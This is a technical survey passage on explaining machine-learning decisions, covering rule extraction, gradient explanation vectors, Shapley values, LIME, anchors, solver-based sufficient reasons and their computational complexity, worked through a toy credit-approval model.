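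One later approach, called distillation, trains the tree on the network's probabilities instead of its classes. The tree can then learn that the network gave a class a probability of 51 percent in one case and 99 percent in another, although both cases were assigned to that class. Other methods, such as DeepRED and ECLAIRE, returned to the network's interior. They use tree learners to describe a deep network's units and combine the results into rules about its inputs.

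Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, show how this works on a network that has learned "exactly one of two inputs is true". A tree learner first looks for a rule that predicts the answer from the last hidden layer, and finds that the answer is yes when one unit's value is above about −0.37. It then looks for rules that use the previous layer to predict whether this unit's value is above that threshold, and continues until it reaches the inputs. Trieu and Son report that the extracted rules stayed highly accurate on two artificial data sets, but accuracy doesn't measure how often the rules and the network agreed.

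In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) instead evolve sets of rules, keeping and recombining the sets that agree most often with the network. They can also favour sets with fewer conditions. They report that performance fell only slightly when they replaced the training data with inputs drawn at random from each feature's range. This is more encouraging than Craven's result for unrealistic examples, but they used only three medical data sets and networks with 48 hidden units.

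Kodavanti and colleagues argue that doctors need rules that stay the same for all patients, and that explanations of single cases can't provide them. A hospital reviewing a model would agree, but this consistency doesn't help a patient for whom the rules and the network give different results.

Researchers have also extended rule extraction to newer kinds of model. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, use logical rules to approximate networks that predict which recipes a person will prefer. Like TREPAN, their method runs the network on sampled inputs, and they apply it to both the whole network and small regions around particular inputs. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) extracts rules from language models that judge whether text is harmful. For one such model, fidelity ranged from 71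 to 98 percent across five data sets, compared with 34 to 71 percent for an earlier method. At 71 percent fidelity, the rules would give a different class from the model in 29 of 100 cases.

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that extracting rules after training always leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap", and proposes networks that people can read exactly as logical formulas. The claim is too strong, since the bank's three rules match its unit perfectly. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that a single decision tree can also reproduce any random forest exactly. But an exact description may be too large to read. Even checking whether a given tree matches a forest on every input is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

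*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) builds rules for the whole model from sufficient reasons for single decisions. The model classifies items using their links to other items. On Cora, a data set of scientific papers linked by citations, the method produced 77 rules that predicted the same class as the model for 90.7 percent of papers, while a competing method needed 318 rules to reach 78.6 percent. Unlike the sufficient reasons for single papers, the general rules do not guarantee the model's decision.

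## Scoring how much each feature counted in one decision

A bank can explain why it refused one applicant without rules that cover all its other applicants. It can run its model on altered copies of that one application, see how the output changes, and give each feature a number for how much it counted. These numbers are called an attribution. Most attribution methods work on any classifier, because they only have to run it. Different methods can give quite different numbers for the same decision, so anyone using one needs to know what it measures.

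### Following the slope of the probability

Rankings of features usually describe a whole data set. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010) use a triangle to show that such a ranking can hide differences between individual points. Points inside the triangle belong to one class and points outside it to the other, and the two features are a point's horizontal and vertical positions. Over all the points, both features matter equally. But near two of the edges, a point's class depends almost entirely on one feature. Both features matter only along the third edge and at the corners.

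Their explanation of a single decision, the explanation vector, is a slope. If the classifier puts the input x₀ in class c, the vector is

ζ(x₀) = the gradient of P(class is not c | x) at x = x₀.

The gradient has one number per feature, the rate at which the probability of a different class rises as that feature increases and the others stay the same. Features with large numbers, positive or negative, matter most at x₀. A positive number means that increasing the feature would make the assigned class less likely. When there are only two classes, Baehrens and colleagues use the gradient of the probability of the positive class, so a positive number means that increasing the feature would make the positive class more likely.

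Suppose the bank's five-input unit gave a probability of approval p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the applicant's score. The slope for each feature is then p(1 − p) times its weight. An applicant with an income, a repayment record, savings and no missed payment has s = 5 and p = 0.993. The slopes are 0.040 for income, 0.027 each for the repayment record and savings, and −0.027 for a missed payment. For every applicant, the slopes are in the same proportion as the weights. The method becomes informative when the proportions vary from input to input, as they do around the triangle and can in a network with hidden layers.

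Many classifiers give only a class, or a score that isn't a probability. For these, Baehrens and colleagues build an imitation of the classifier that does give probabilities:

1. Run the classifier on a set of examples and record the class it gives each one.
2. To estimate the probabilities at a point x, weight every example by its closeness to x, using a bell-shaped curve k of width σ.
3. Take the probability of class c to be the share of the total weight that belongs to examples in class c, that is, Σ k(x − xᵢ) over the examples in c, divided by Σ k(x − xᵢ) over all of them.
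4. Choose the σ for which the imitation and the classifier disagree least often.
5. Calculate the gradient of the imitation's probability.

On images of handwritten twos and eights, the imitation's labels differed from the classifier's on 2 percent of the test examples. More examples are easy to get, since the classifier can label any number of generated ones, but Baehrens and colleagues warn that imitating the classifier requires care when there are many features.

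### What the slopes showed about chemicals

The main experiment used results for 6,512 compounds from the Ames test, a laboratory test of whether a chemical causes mutations in DNA. Baehrens and colleagues described each compound by how often it contained each of 142 molecular substructures. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, which gives probabilities directly, on 2,000 compounds and calculated explanation vectors for the other 4,512.

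Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures in the list tend to cause mutations and that five counteract them. For nine of the ten, the slopes were mostly positive, as expected. Ranked by average slope among all 142 substructures, those nine had a mean rank of 19. The tenth, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked 81st, probably because very few compounds contained it. The five protective substructures had a mean rank of 138, almost at the bottom.

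The result for steroids is more interesting because no overall ranking could have shown it. A substructure called an epoxide usually makes a compound more likely to cause mutations. Among compounds with epoxides, almost all the non-steroids had positive slopes for this feature, while almost all the steroids had slopes just below zero. Chemists had known since the 1980s that steroids are immune to this effect, but the classifier had not been given that information.

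This is good evidence that the classifier had learned some real chemistry and that the slopes could reveal it, but weaker evidence that people asking about a single decision need a slope. At the centre of a cluster of similar examples, the probability of the assigned class can peak, making every slope zero even if one feature separates that cluster from all the others. Baehrens and colleagues point out that second derivatives can still identify the feature, though not whether raising or lowering it matters. If the probability is flat over a whole region, the slopes give no explanation at all. This happens with the bank's original unit, whose output is flat everywhere except at the threshold, where it jumps from refusal to approval.

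### Were decision trees really the only alternative?

Baehrens and colleagues are wrong to write that decision trees were the only existing method that could explain individual decisions. Their own article describes a 2008 method by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko that explained single decisions of neural networks and other models by leaving out features, and a 2007 method that varied a network's inputs one at a time for a single case. Gallant's MACIE had justified single conclusions of a network in the 1980s.

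Some classifiers other than decision trees also come with explanations built in. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give the example of naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier in which each feature adds a separate amount to the logarithm of the odds. They consider this one of the main reasons it is often used in medical diagnosis. Baehrens and colleagues added a method that works with continuous features and considers changes in any direction, including changes to several features at once.

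### Leaving out one feature

The score in the 2008 method is a subtraction:

score of feature i = f(x) − f(x without feature i),

where f is the model's output, usually the probability of the class in question. A model with n features needs only n + 1 runs if there is one replacement for each missing value. But most models can't run with a value missing, so somebody has to decide what "without" means. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, compare three common choices:

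- Replace the feature with a fixed baseline value, such as "no savings".
- Average the model's output over values drawn from the data, ignoring what the other features are.
- Average over values that are realistic given the features that remain.

The third choice sounds the most sensible, and Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, argue that it is the only one consistent with the rules of probability. But it can also give credit to a feature the model ignores. If the bank's applicants had phone contracts exactly when they had steady incomes, knowing about either would reveal the other, so the Shapley method described below would give the two equal scores, although the phone contract has weight 0. Someone studying the applicants might accept that, but it would mislead someone checking what the model uses. The third choice is also harder to calculate and more prone to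 error, so in practice people mostly use the first two.

The applicant has an income, a repayment record, savings and no missed payment. If the missed payment is held at false, the unit approves exactly when "x1 and (x2 or x3)" is true, that is, when the applicant has an income and either a repayment record or savings. The baseline applicant has none of the three, and approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. Without the income the unit refuses, so income scores 1 − 0 = 1. Without the repayment record it still approves because of the savings, so the record scores 1 − 1 = 0. Savings also score 0, because without them the unit still approves on the repayment record.

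As in the sensitivity analysis of the 1990s, the zeros mean only that the repayment record and the savings can replace each other, not that they were irrelevant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate the problem with "1 OR 1". Hiding either value leaves the result at 1, so each appears to contribute nothing, although together they determine the result.

### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's solution is to leave out every possible combination of features. To turn the results into one number per feature, they use a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Let v(S) be the model's output when it has only the features in the set S. With n features in all, the score of feature i is

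φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S.

An easier way to do the sum by hand is to start from the baseline and restore the applicant's facts one at a time, in some order. A fact's score is the change caused by restoring it, averaged over all possible orders. The example has three facts and therefore six orders. In the four orders where income comes second or third, restoring it turns refusal into approval. In the other two, income comes first and the second fact turns refusal into approval. That fact is the repayment record in one order and savings in the other. The scores are 4/6 for income and 1/6 each for the repayment record and savings, or about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17.

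Shapley's formula is the only one that meets four conditions:

- The scores add up to the whole change in output.
- Two features that always have the same effect get the same score.
- A feature that never has any effect gets 0.
- If two games are added together, so are the scores.

The first three are easy to defend to an applicant. The fourth is mathematically convenient, but it's harder to see why someone asking about a refusal should care about it.

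In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) give a related set of conditions. The most important, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. They prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one amount per feature, only Shapley values satisfy their conditions. They call Shapley values calculated from a model's expected output SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

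The proof applies only after someone has decided how to remove features, and that decision can change the scores a great deal. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 80 percent of the bank's applicants have an income and half have each of the other two facts, all independently. If the program draws missing values from these applicants, it starts from an average approval rate of 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 percent instead of 0 percent. The scores become 0.18 for income and 0.11 for each of the others, which add up to the remaining 0.40. Income now counts for less than twice as much as savings, down from four times as much.

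### How many runs it takes

With n features there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is over a million for 20 features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore estimate each score by sampling:

1. Draw a random order of the features and a random input y.
2. Make a copy of y in which the features that come before feature i in the order have the explained input's values.
3. Make a second copy that also has the explained input's value for feature i.
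4. Run the model on both copies and subtract the first output from the second.
5. Repeat m times and average the differences.

In the worst case, getting 99 percent of the scores within 0.01 of their true values takes about 65,000 repetitions per feature, regardless of the number of features. Real models need far fewer. In tests, about 1,000 per feature gave a reasonably small error. On a 2009 laptop, most explanations took less than a minute, but one for a model of heart-rhythm data with 279 features took more than an hour.

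They draw y as if all values of a feature were equally common. For the bank, this means giving each of the two income values a probability of one half, and the scores for the same applicant become 0.46, 0.08 and 0.08.

Lundberg and Lee give shortcuts for particular kinds of model. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. The earlier table of points compared an applicant with the bank's average in this way, so it already contained the Shapley values for the score, though not for the decision.

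They also tested whether Shapley values match people's own judgements. In one story, three men earn money according to the best score any of them gets on a quiz. They score 5, 4 and 0, so together they earn $5. When 52 people divided the credit, their most common answer matched the Shapley values of 3, 2 and 0. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, objects that the article doesn't give the instructions participants received. A more basic problem is that a story about sharing money tends to make people think about fair shares, which may not be what an applicant who has just been refused credit is thinking about.

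### Fitting a simple model near the input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). Like TREPAN, LIME trains a simple surrogate to imitate the classifier, but the surrogate only has to match it near one input.

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
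2. Make N copies, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original.
5. Choose at most K parts and fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs. Its coefficients are the scores.

If f is the classifier, g the surrogate and z an altered copy, the surrogate minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

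where D is the distance between the copy and the original input x. A small σ makes the surrogate concentrate on copies that are nearly identical to the original.

The user has to choose the parts, what replaces a missing part, the number of copies, the length of the explanation, the distance measure and σ. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 copies and ten words in their main experiments. With 5,000 copies, explaining one decision took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 trees and about ten minutes for a large image network. Because the copies are random, the explanation is uncertain, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that this uncertainty deserves attention.

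An advantage of dividing the input into recognisable parts is that LIME's scores refer to words even if the classifier turns those words into long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. One of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples is a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and was right on 94 percent of held-out messages. LIME's explanation of a single message was enough to show that something was badly wrong, because the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

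Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME against known answers by training readable classifiers that used at most ten words for any one book or DVD review. LIME found more than 90 percent of the words the classifiers used. The gradient method of Baehrens and colleagues found fewer, as did a procedure that removed one word at a time. That procedure did especially badly on decision trees because removing a single word often did not change the prediction.

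These figures are impressive, but they measure only the share of the relevant words that LIME found. If a decision depended on four words, LIME could list all four along with six irrelevant ones and still score 100%.

A linear surrogate also can't express every reason for a decision. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels photographs "retro" if they have a sepia tint. Greying out patches won't reveal this, because the tint isn't in any particular patch. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. That would be worth doing every time, since a list of ten scores looks just as convincing when the fit is poor.

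### One approval, six sets of scores

The table gives the scores for the approved applicant. The two surrogates are fitted to all eight combinations of the three facts instead of a random sample, and use the all-false baseline.

| Method | Income | Repayment record | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out one fact, all-false baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, all-false baseline | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
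| Shapley values, all combinations equally common | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Shapley values, the bank's applicants | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Linear surrogate, all combinations weighted equally | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Linear surrogate, each change cuts the weight to a quarter | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

All of these are arithmetically correct and put income first, but they combine the model's outputs differently. As the surrogate's neighbourhood shrinks, its scores approach 1, 0 and 0, because eventually only the copies with a single change matter, which is the same as leaving out one fact at a time.

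Lundberg and Lee found weights that make the surrogate's scores equal the Shapley values. A copy that keeps k of M parts gets the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)],

where C(M, k) is the number of ways of choosing k parts from M. The formula gives an infinite weight to the complete input and to the baseline, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly on both. With three facts, the other six combinations all get a weight of 1/3, and the fitted scores are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. This method, Kernel SHAP, needs fewer runs of the model than Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling for similar accuracy.

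LIME's usual weights are chosen by rule of thumb, and its scores don't have to add up to any particular total. With equal weights, the scores here add up to 1.25, although the output rose only from 0 to 1.

### Which question the applicant is asking

An applicant who wants to know which single fact the approval depends on should get the scores computed by leaving out one fact at a time. Leaving out the income would have changed the approval to a refusal, but leaving out either of the other two facts would not. The method takes little compute, and its scores are easy to put into words. It's a poor choice when features can stand in for one another, as words in a text often can.

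Shapley values suit someone who wants to divide the difference between this output and a reference output among the features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko explain why a naive Bayes model gave a woman in third class on the Titanic a 67 percent chance of survival, compared with a survival rate of 32 percent among all passengers. Being female raised her chance a lot, being in third class lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly. Because these amounts add up to the difference, they are easier to compare between passengers and between models.

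An individual Shapley value doesn't correspond to anything a person could do or check. The applicant's 0.17 for savings, for example, is an average over imaginary applicants who acquire their facts in different orders. Camburu suspects that readers will ignore the exact values and look only at the signs and the ranking.

Even the ranking can mislead. Camburu imagines a model that rates film reviews. It gives 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. A review that calls a film nice and then very good gets 0.9. The model would have given the same rating without the word "nice", but the Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and only 0.116 for "very". "Nice" gets credit because it would have raised the rating if the other words had been missing.

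Shapley values also can't distinguish facts that are both necessary from facts that can replace each other. If approval required both savings and a repayment record, each would score 1/2 against a baseline of neither. If either were enough, an applicant with both would again get 1/2 and 1/2. Leaving out one fact at a time gives scores of 1 and 1 in the first case and 0 and 0 in the second, so both kinds of score are worth reporting. For n facts, the leave-one-out scores take at most n + 1 extra runs.

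A LIME surrogate describes how the output tends to change when parts of the input are removed. It is most useful to a developer looking for suspicious words or patches in a long input, where a short list is easier to read than a score for every word or patch. It is less useful to an applicant, because the scores depend on a neighbourhood that someone else chose.

Slopes show which small changes would affect the probability fastest. They make sense for a chemist adjusting a compound, but less sense for facts that are either true or false.

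With only three facts, the bank doesn't need scores. It can try all eight combinations and tell the applicant that it approved the request because of the income together with either the repayment record or the savings. Scores become useful when there are too many features for such a sentence.

### What people use now

Carrillo and colleagues report that by June 2020 Google Scholar listed 3,236 citations of LIME, 1,212 of Lundberg and Lee's article, 503 of explanation vectors and 195 of the 2008 method of leaving out one feature. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) describes SHAP as one of the most used approaches, especially in biology and medicine, but very slow.

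SHAP and LIME were still standard tools in 2025 and 2026, especially for tabular data. Simpler methods are also still used, such as the single-feature curves in the credit interface that Xuan and colleagues tested. Carrillo and colleagues trace such curves to a 2015 method called individual conditional expectation, which resembles the sensitivity analysis of the 1990s but omits the averaging.

The same methods work on a classifier built from a language model, such as one that decides whether a message is abusive. The program keeps the instructions to the model fixed, removes words or sentences from the message, and records how the probability of "abusive" changes. Slopes are less convenient because they require the model's weights, which companies often keep private, and because a word can't be increased by a small amount.

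The number of model runs matters more here than it did for a credit model. For a message of 20 sentences, leaving out one sentence at a time takes 21 runs. LIME with 5,000 copies takes 5,000 runs. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling, with 1,000 repetitions per sentence and two runs per repetition, takes 40,000. Scoring sentences instead of words requires fewer runs, but it can't show which word in a sentence mattered.

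Removing text can also change its meaning. "I would not hurt you" becomes a threat without "not". A large score for "not" correctly shows that the model's output depends on it, but a moderator who sees the score still has to work out why. If the service returns only the class, not a probability, most removals will appear to have no effect, and the scores will depend on the few that reverse the decision.

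A language model can also write out reasons for its own decision, which takes less computation and is much easier to read. But a written reason may not describe how the model reached its answer. Camburu trained networks, far weaker than current language models, to write explanations along with their answers and found that one could produce explanations that contradicted each other. A moderator can check a written reason by removing the words it mentions and running the classifier again.

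## Finding conditions that guarantee one decision, and what that costs

A sufficient reason is a set of facts about an applicant that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are. Knowing how much each fact counted doesn't show the applicant which facts were enough. Finding a sufficient reason is simple for a decision tree or a single unit. For a network with hidden layers, a program has to establish that no combination of the other facts would change the decision, and there are usually far too many combinations to try.

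### Dropping features with the help of a solver

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, pass this problem to a solver, a program that receives a list of constraints and either finds values that meet all of them or proves that there are none. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write the network as constraints that link its inputs to its output.
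2. Fix every feature at the value it has in the input to be explained.
3. Release one feature and ask the solver for an input that matches all the fixed features but gets a different class.
4. If there is no such input, leave the feature free. If there is one, fix the feature again.
5. Do the same for each of the other features in turn.

The features still fixed at the end form a minimal sufficient reason. None of them can be released, because each was necessary when the program tested it, and releasing more features afterwards can only make the class easier to change. The search calls the solver once per feature.

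Each unit in these networks outputs its weighted sum if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. For each unit, the constraints include a variable that indicates which of the two cases applies. Once all these variables have values, the remaining constraints are linear and easy to solve. Twenty units allow about a million combinations, but a good solver can rule out large groups of them at once.

Gallant's range test could keep a condition that the decision didn't need. The solver also avoids this mistake because the constraints tie all the hidden units to the same inputs.

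The order in which the program releases features affects the result. Suppose a bank applicant has no income, no repayment record, no savings and no missed payments. If the program releases income first, it ends with "no repayment record and no savings". If it releases income last, it ends with "no income", which is half as long.

To be sure of finding a smallest reason, Ignatiev and colleagues use the solver's counterexamples. For the same applicant, the search could go like this:

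1. With nothing fixed, the solver finds an approved applicant who has an income and a repayment record. Any sufficient reason must therefore include "no income" or "no repayment record", or it would also cover that person.
2. The program tries "no repayment record" alone. The solver finds an approved applicant with an income and savings, so the reason must also include "no income" or "no savings".
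3. The smallest set that meets both demands is "no income". The solver finds no approved applicant without an income, and the search ends.

In the worst case, the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of features.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested both searches on networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. On 12 tables of data with 9 to 32 features, finding a minimal reason took less than a second on average. But the reasons were often long. For the Cleveland heart data, they included 9.2 of the 13 readings on average, and some patients' reasons included all 13. Searching for a smallest reason reduced the average only to 8.9 and took about six times as long. For three of the tables, the search for smallest reasons did not finish within the half-hour limit.

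Images were harder. For networks that distinguished two handwritten digits, a minimal reason took 53 seconds to find and kept 64 percent of the 784 pixels on average, and no search for a smallest reason finished within an hour. When the program released pixels starting from the top left corner, it tended to keep those at the bottom of the picture. The resulting reasons were logically correct but explained little to a person looking at the digit. Releasing the pixels furthest from the centre first gave reasons that looked more sensible.

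### Anchors: conditions that are nearly always enough

If nobody can write the model as constraints, or the solver is too slow, a program can estimate by sampling how reliable a rule is. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, two years after they introduced LIME, define an anchor as a rule that applies to the input and almost always gives the model's class. They measure two properties of a rule A for an input x:

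precision(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), for a random input z to which A applies

coverage(A) = the probability that A applies to a random input z

An anchor's precision must reach a threshold, set at 95 percent. Among the rules that reach it, the program picks the one with the greatest coverage.

The simplest version of the search begins with an empty rule, which applies to everyone, and repeatedly adds the condition that raises precision most. The table shows this search for the bank's applicant with an income, a repayment record and a phone contract, but no savings and no missed payments. It assumes that all 32 combinations of inputs are equally likely.

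| Rule for approval | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 25% | 1 |
| x1 | 50% | 1/2 |
| x1 and x2 | 75% | 1/4 |
| x1 and x2 and not x5 | 100% | 1/8 |

The rule "x1 and x2" fails for a quarter of the people it covers, namely those with a missed payment and no savings. Adding "not x5" excludes them but halves the rule's coverage.

For a real model, the program estimates these precisions by drawing random inputs that satisfy each candidate rule and running the model on them. It uses most of its runs on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart, and it accepts a rule only when the estimate shows with 95 percent confidence that the precision is high enough. One bad early choice could spoil the search, so the full version keeps the ten best candidates at each stage. Each explanation in the article took a few seconds to a few minutes.

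An anchor depends on which inputs the program draws. Suppose half the bank's applicants had savings and, independently, one in 20 had recently missed a payment. The precision of "x1 and x2" would then be 97.5 percent, so the search would stop and the explanation would leave out missed payments. Someone who relied on it and then missed a payment could get a different decision from the one they expected. A sufficient reason from a solver would include the missed payment however rare it was.

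Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people predict a model's behaviour. Their 26 participants, students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course, saw predictions with explanations and then predicted the model's answers to new cases, with the option to reply "I don't know". The table shows the results after one explanation, in percent.

| Model's task | Correct when answering, LIME | Correct when answering, anchors | Cases answered, LIME | Cases answered, anchors |
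|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income | 68.3 | 100.0 | 89.2 | 43.1 |
| Predicting rearrest | 98.1 | 97.8 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
| Questions about a first picture | 57.5 | 93.0 | 71.5 | 31.9 |
| Questions about a second picture | 76.3 | 98.9 | 54.2 | 27.3 |

People shown anchors answered less often but were usually right when they did, and they took roughly half as long per answer, or less. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute this to clear coverage, meaning that a reader can see whether a rule applies to a new case, whereas a list of scores doesn't show which other cases it applies to.

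Whether anchors did better depends on how much harm a mistake would do. On the income task, people with LIME gave about 61 correct answers and 28 wrong ones per 100 cases, while those with anchors gave about 43 correct answers and no wrong ones. A doctor deciding when to trust a model would probably prefer anchors, but someone who had to guess every time might not. The advantage of anchors was also less consistent after people saw a second explanation. On the income task, they were then right 87.4 percent of the time with anchors and 89.9 percent with LIME.

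Anchors are least helpful for borderline decisions. The classifier gave one man in the income data only a 57 percent probability of earning more than $50,000. His anchor needed nine conditions, including his age, race and occupation, because almost any change to his record reversed the prediction.

### Is one decision always cheaper to explain?

Ribeiro and colleagues start from the common assumption that a model can be too complex to explain as a whole while its single decisions are simple enough to explain. This is often true of the length of an explanation, but Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) found in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that it is often not true of the computation needed to find one.

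Their results use classes of problem that computer scientists have defined according to how the work grows with the size of the model:

- Polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube.
- NP: the right piece of evidence can quickly confirm a "yes".
- coNP: the right piece of evidence can quickly confirm a "no". Whether some facts are sufficient for a network's decision is a coNP question, because one counterexample proves that they are not.
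- Σ₂ᴾ: a "yes" has evidence, but checking the evidence is itself a coNP problem. Whether a network's decision has a sufficient reason of at most five facts is a question of this kind.
- #P: the task is to count how many solutions there are, not just to find out whether there is one.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any problem complete for one of the last four classes, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

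Bassan and colleagues compare local and global forms of the same task, for models with true-or-false features. To check a reason for one decision, the program fixes some of the input's values and tests whether they determine the class. In the global form, it is given only a list of features and tests whether knowing their values would determine the class for every possible input. For the bank's unit, the list "income, repayment record, savings, missed payment" passes this test, and no shorter list does.

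Finding the smallest reason can also be done for one decision or for the whole model. So can counting completions, which means working out how often the class stays the same when the features outside a fixed set vary. For the approved applicant, fixing the income and the repayment record keeps the decision the same in 75 percent of completions. Averaged over all 32 possible applicants, fixing these two features keeps it the same in 81 percent.

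| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a reason, one decision | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Check a reason, all inputs | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest, one decision | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Find the smallest, all inputs | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Count completions, one decision | #P-complete | polynomial | #P-complete |
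| Count completions, all inputs | #P-complete | polynomial | #P-complete |

For linear models, such as the bank's unit, checking a reason or finding the smallest one is easier for one decision than for all inputs, as is commonly assumed. For trees and networks, finding the smallest reason is harder for one decision than for all inputs. Counting is in the same complexity class whether it covers one decision or all inputs.

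With a linear model, a question about all applicants is harder to answer than a question about one. Suppose the bank adds a sixth input with weight 1 and wants to know whether it can ever affect a decision. For one applicant, the other five inputs give a known total, and the bank only has to check whether adding 1 takes it above zero. For all applicants, the bank has to check whether any combination of the weights 6, 4, 4 and −4, less 9, gives a total above −1 but not above 0. All 16 combinations give odd totals, so none does, and the sixth input never matters. With 60 inputs there would be more than a billion billion combinations. In their proof, Bassan and colleagues use the subset-sum problem, which is to find out whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target.

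In trees and networks, a single decision can have an enormous number of minimal reasons, so a program may have to search through many to be sure of the smallest. But only one minimal set of features determines the class of every input. To see why, suppose that two sets, S and T, each determine the class of every input, and take any two inputs, a and b, that agree on the features S and T share. We can then build a third input with a's values on S and b's values on T. It must get the same class as a, because it matches a on S, and the same class as b, because it matches b on T. So a and b have the same class, which means that the shared features are enough by themselves. A program can therefore drop unneeded features in any order and always reach the same smallest set.

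This proof assumes that every combination of values is possible. If the bank's applicants had phone contracts exactly when they had incomes, either feature could replace the other, and there would be two minimal sets.

The result for networks is correct, but it is easy to read too much into it. The global set contains every feature that can ever affect a decision. In the bank example, it shows only that the phone contract is irrelevant. It doesn't show whether income is indispensable or whether savings can replace a repayment record. In a large network, nearly every feature probably affects the decision for some input, so the set would exclude almost nothing. Finding the set is much easier than describing the whole model with rules.

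The comparison also assumes that the applicant wants the smallest reason. Finding any minimal reason takes one solver call per feature, the same number as finding the global set. Ignatiev and colleagues gained little from smallest reasons on the heart data, so any minimal reason should be enough for most people.

### Necessary conditions and approximate answers

Other kinds of global explanation can also take little computation. Calautti and colleagues (2025) study conditions that every input of a class must meet, and allow these conditions to compare features, such as "x2 and x3 have the same value". If two conditions are both necessary, so is their combination. A program can therefore test each possible comparison separately and combine those that pass, and the number of tests is manageable. For a network, each test is still a coNP problem, so the program needs a solver.

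For the bank's approvals, this produces only "steady income". That is useful to know, and a condition such as "the applicant is male" would immediately reveal a bias. But the unit refuses half of the possible applicants who have a steady income, and the condition doesn't explain those refusals.

Someone who can't find the best set of features may accept one that is nearly as good. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, published in November 2026, describes settings in which one can find such a set for the whole model but not for one decision. The aim is to choose at most k features so that two random inputs that agree on them are as likely as possible to get the same class. The 81 percent for income and repayment record is this probability for those two features.

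Fixing another feature can lower the measure for a single input, but never its average over all inputs. For the approved applicant, fixing the income and the repayment record gives 75 percent, but fixing the lack of savings as well reduces this to 50 percent, because approval then depends on the missed payment. A program that adds one fact at a time can therefore lower the measure along the way. Averaged over all applicants, adding savings to the two features raises the figure from 81 to 87.5 percent.

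Earlier work by Bassan and others used this property to show that when the inputs come from a fixed data set and certain other conditions hold, adding the best feature at each step gives a global set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. No such guarantee is possible for one decision. The 2026 method instead covers all possible inputs, provided the features are independent. It breaks the model's output into terms that each depend on a particular group of features, estimates the largest terms by running the model, and uses them to choose the set. With high probability, the result is within a chosen error ε of the best.

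Even with this guarantee, the method is practical only for small sets. Its running time grows with a power of (ck/ε)ᵏ, where c is the largest number of values a feature can have. For five true-or-false features and an error of 0.1, that quantity is 10 billion.

### What the worst case means for a particular model

A completeness result means that no known method is fast on every model of a given kind, but a particular bank's model may still be quick to explain. The subset-sum problem, for example, is hard only when the numbers have many digits. If a credit score has 60 inputs with whole-number weights no larger than 100, there are at most 6,001 different totals, and a program can list them all in a moment.

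A model's structure can also make guaranteed reasons easier to find. In a neural additive model, each feature has its own small network, and the model adds up their outputs. According to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), this structure reduces the number of solver calls needed to find a smallest reason from exponential to logarithmic, and each call concerns only one of the small networks. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) proves that allowing features to interact makes the worst case hard again, but its method still finds guaranteed reasons on standard test problems.

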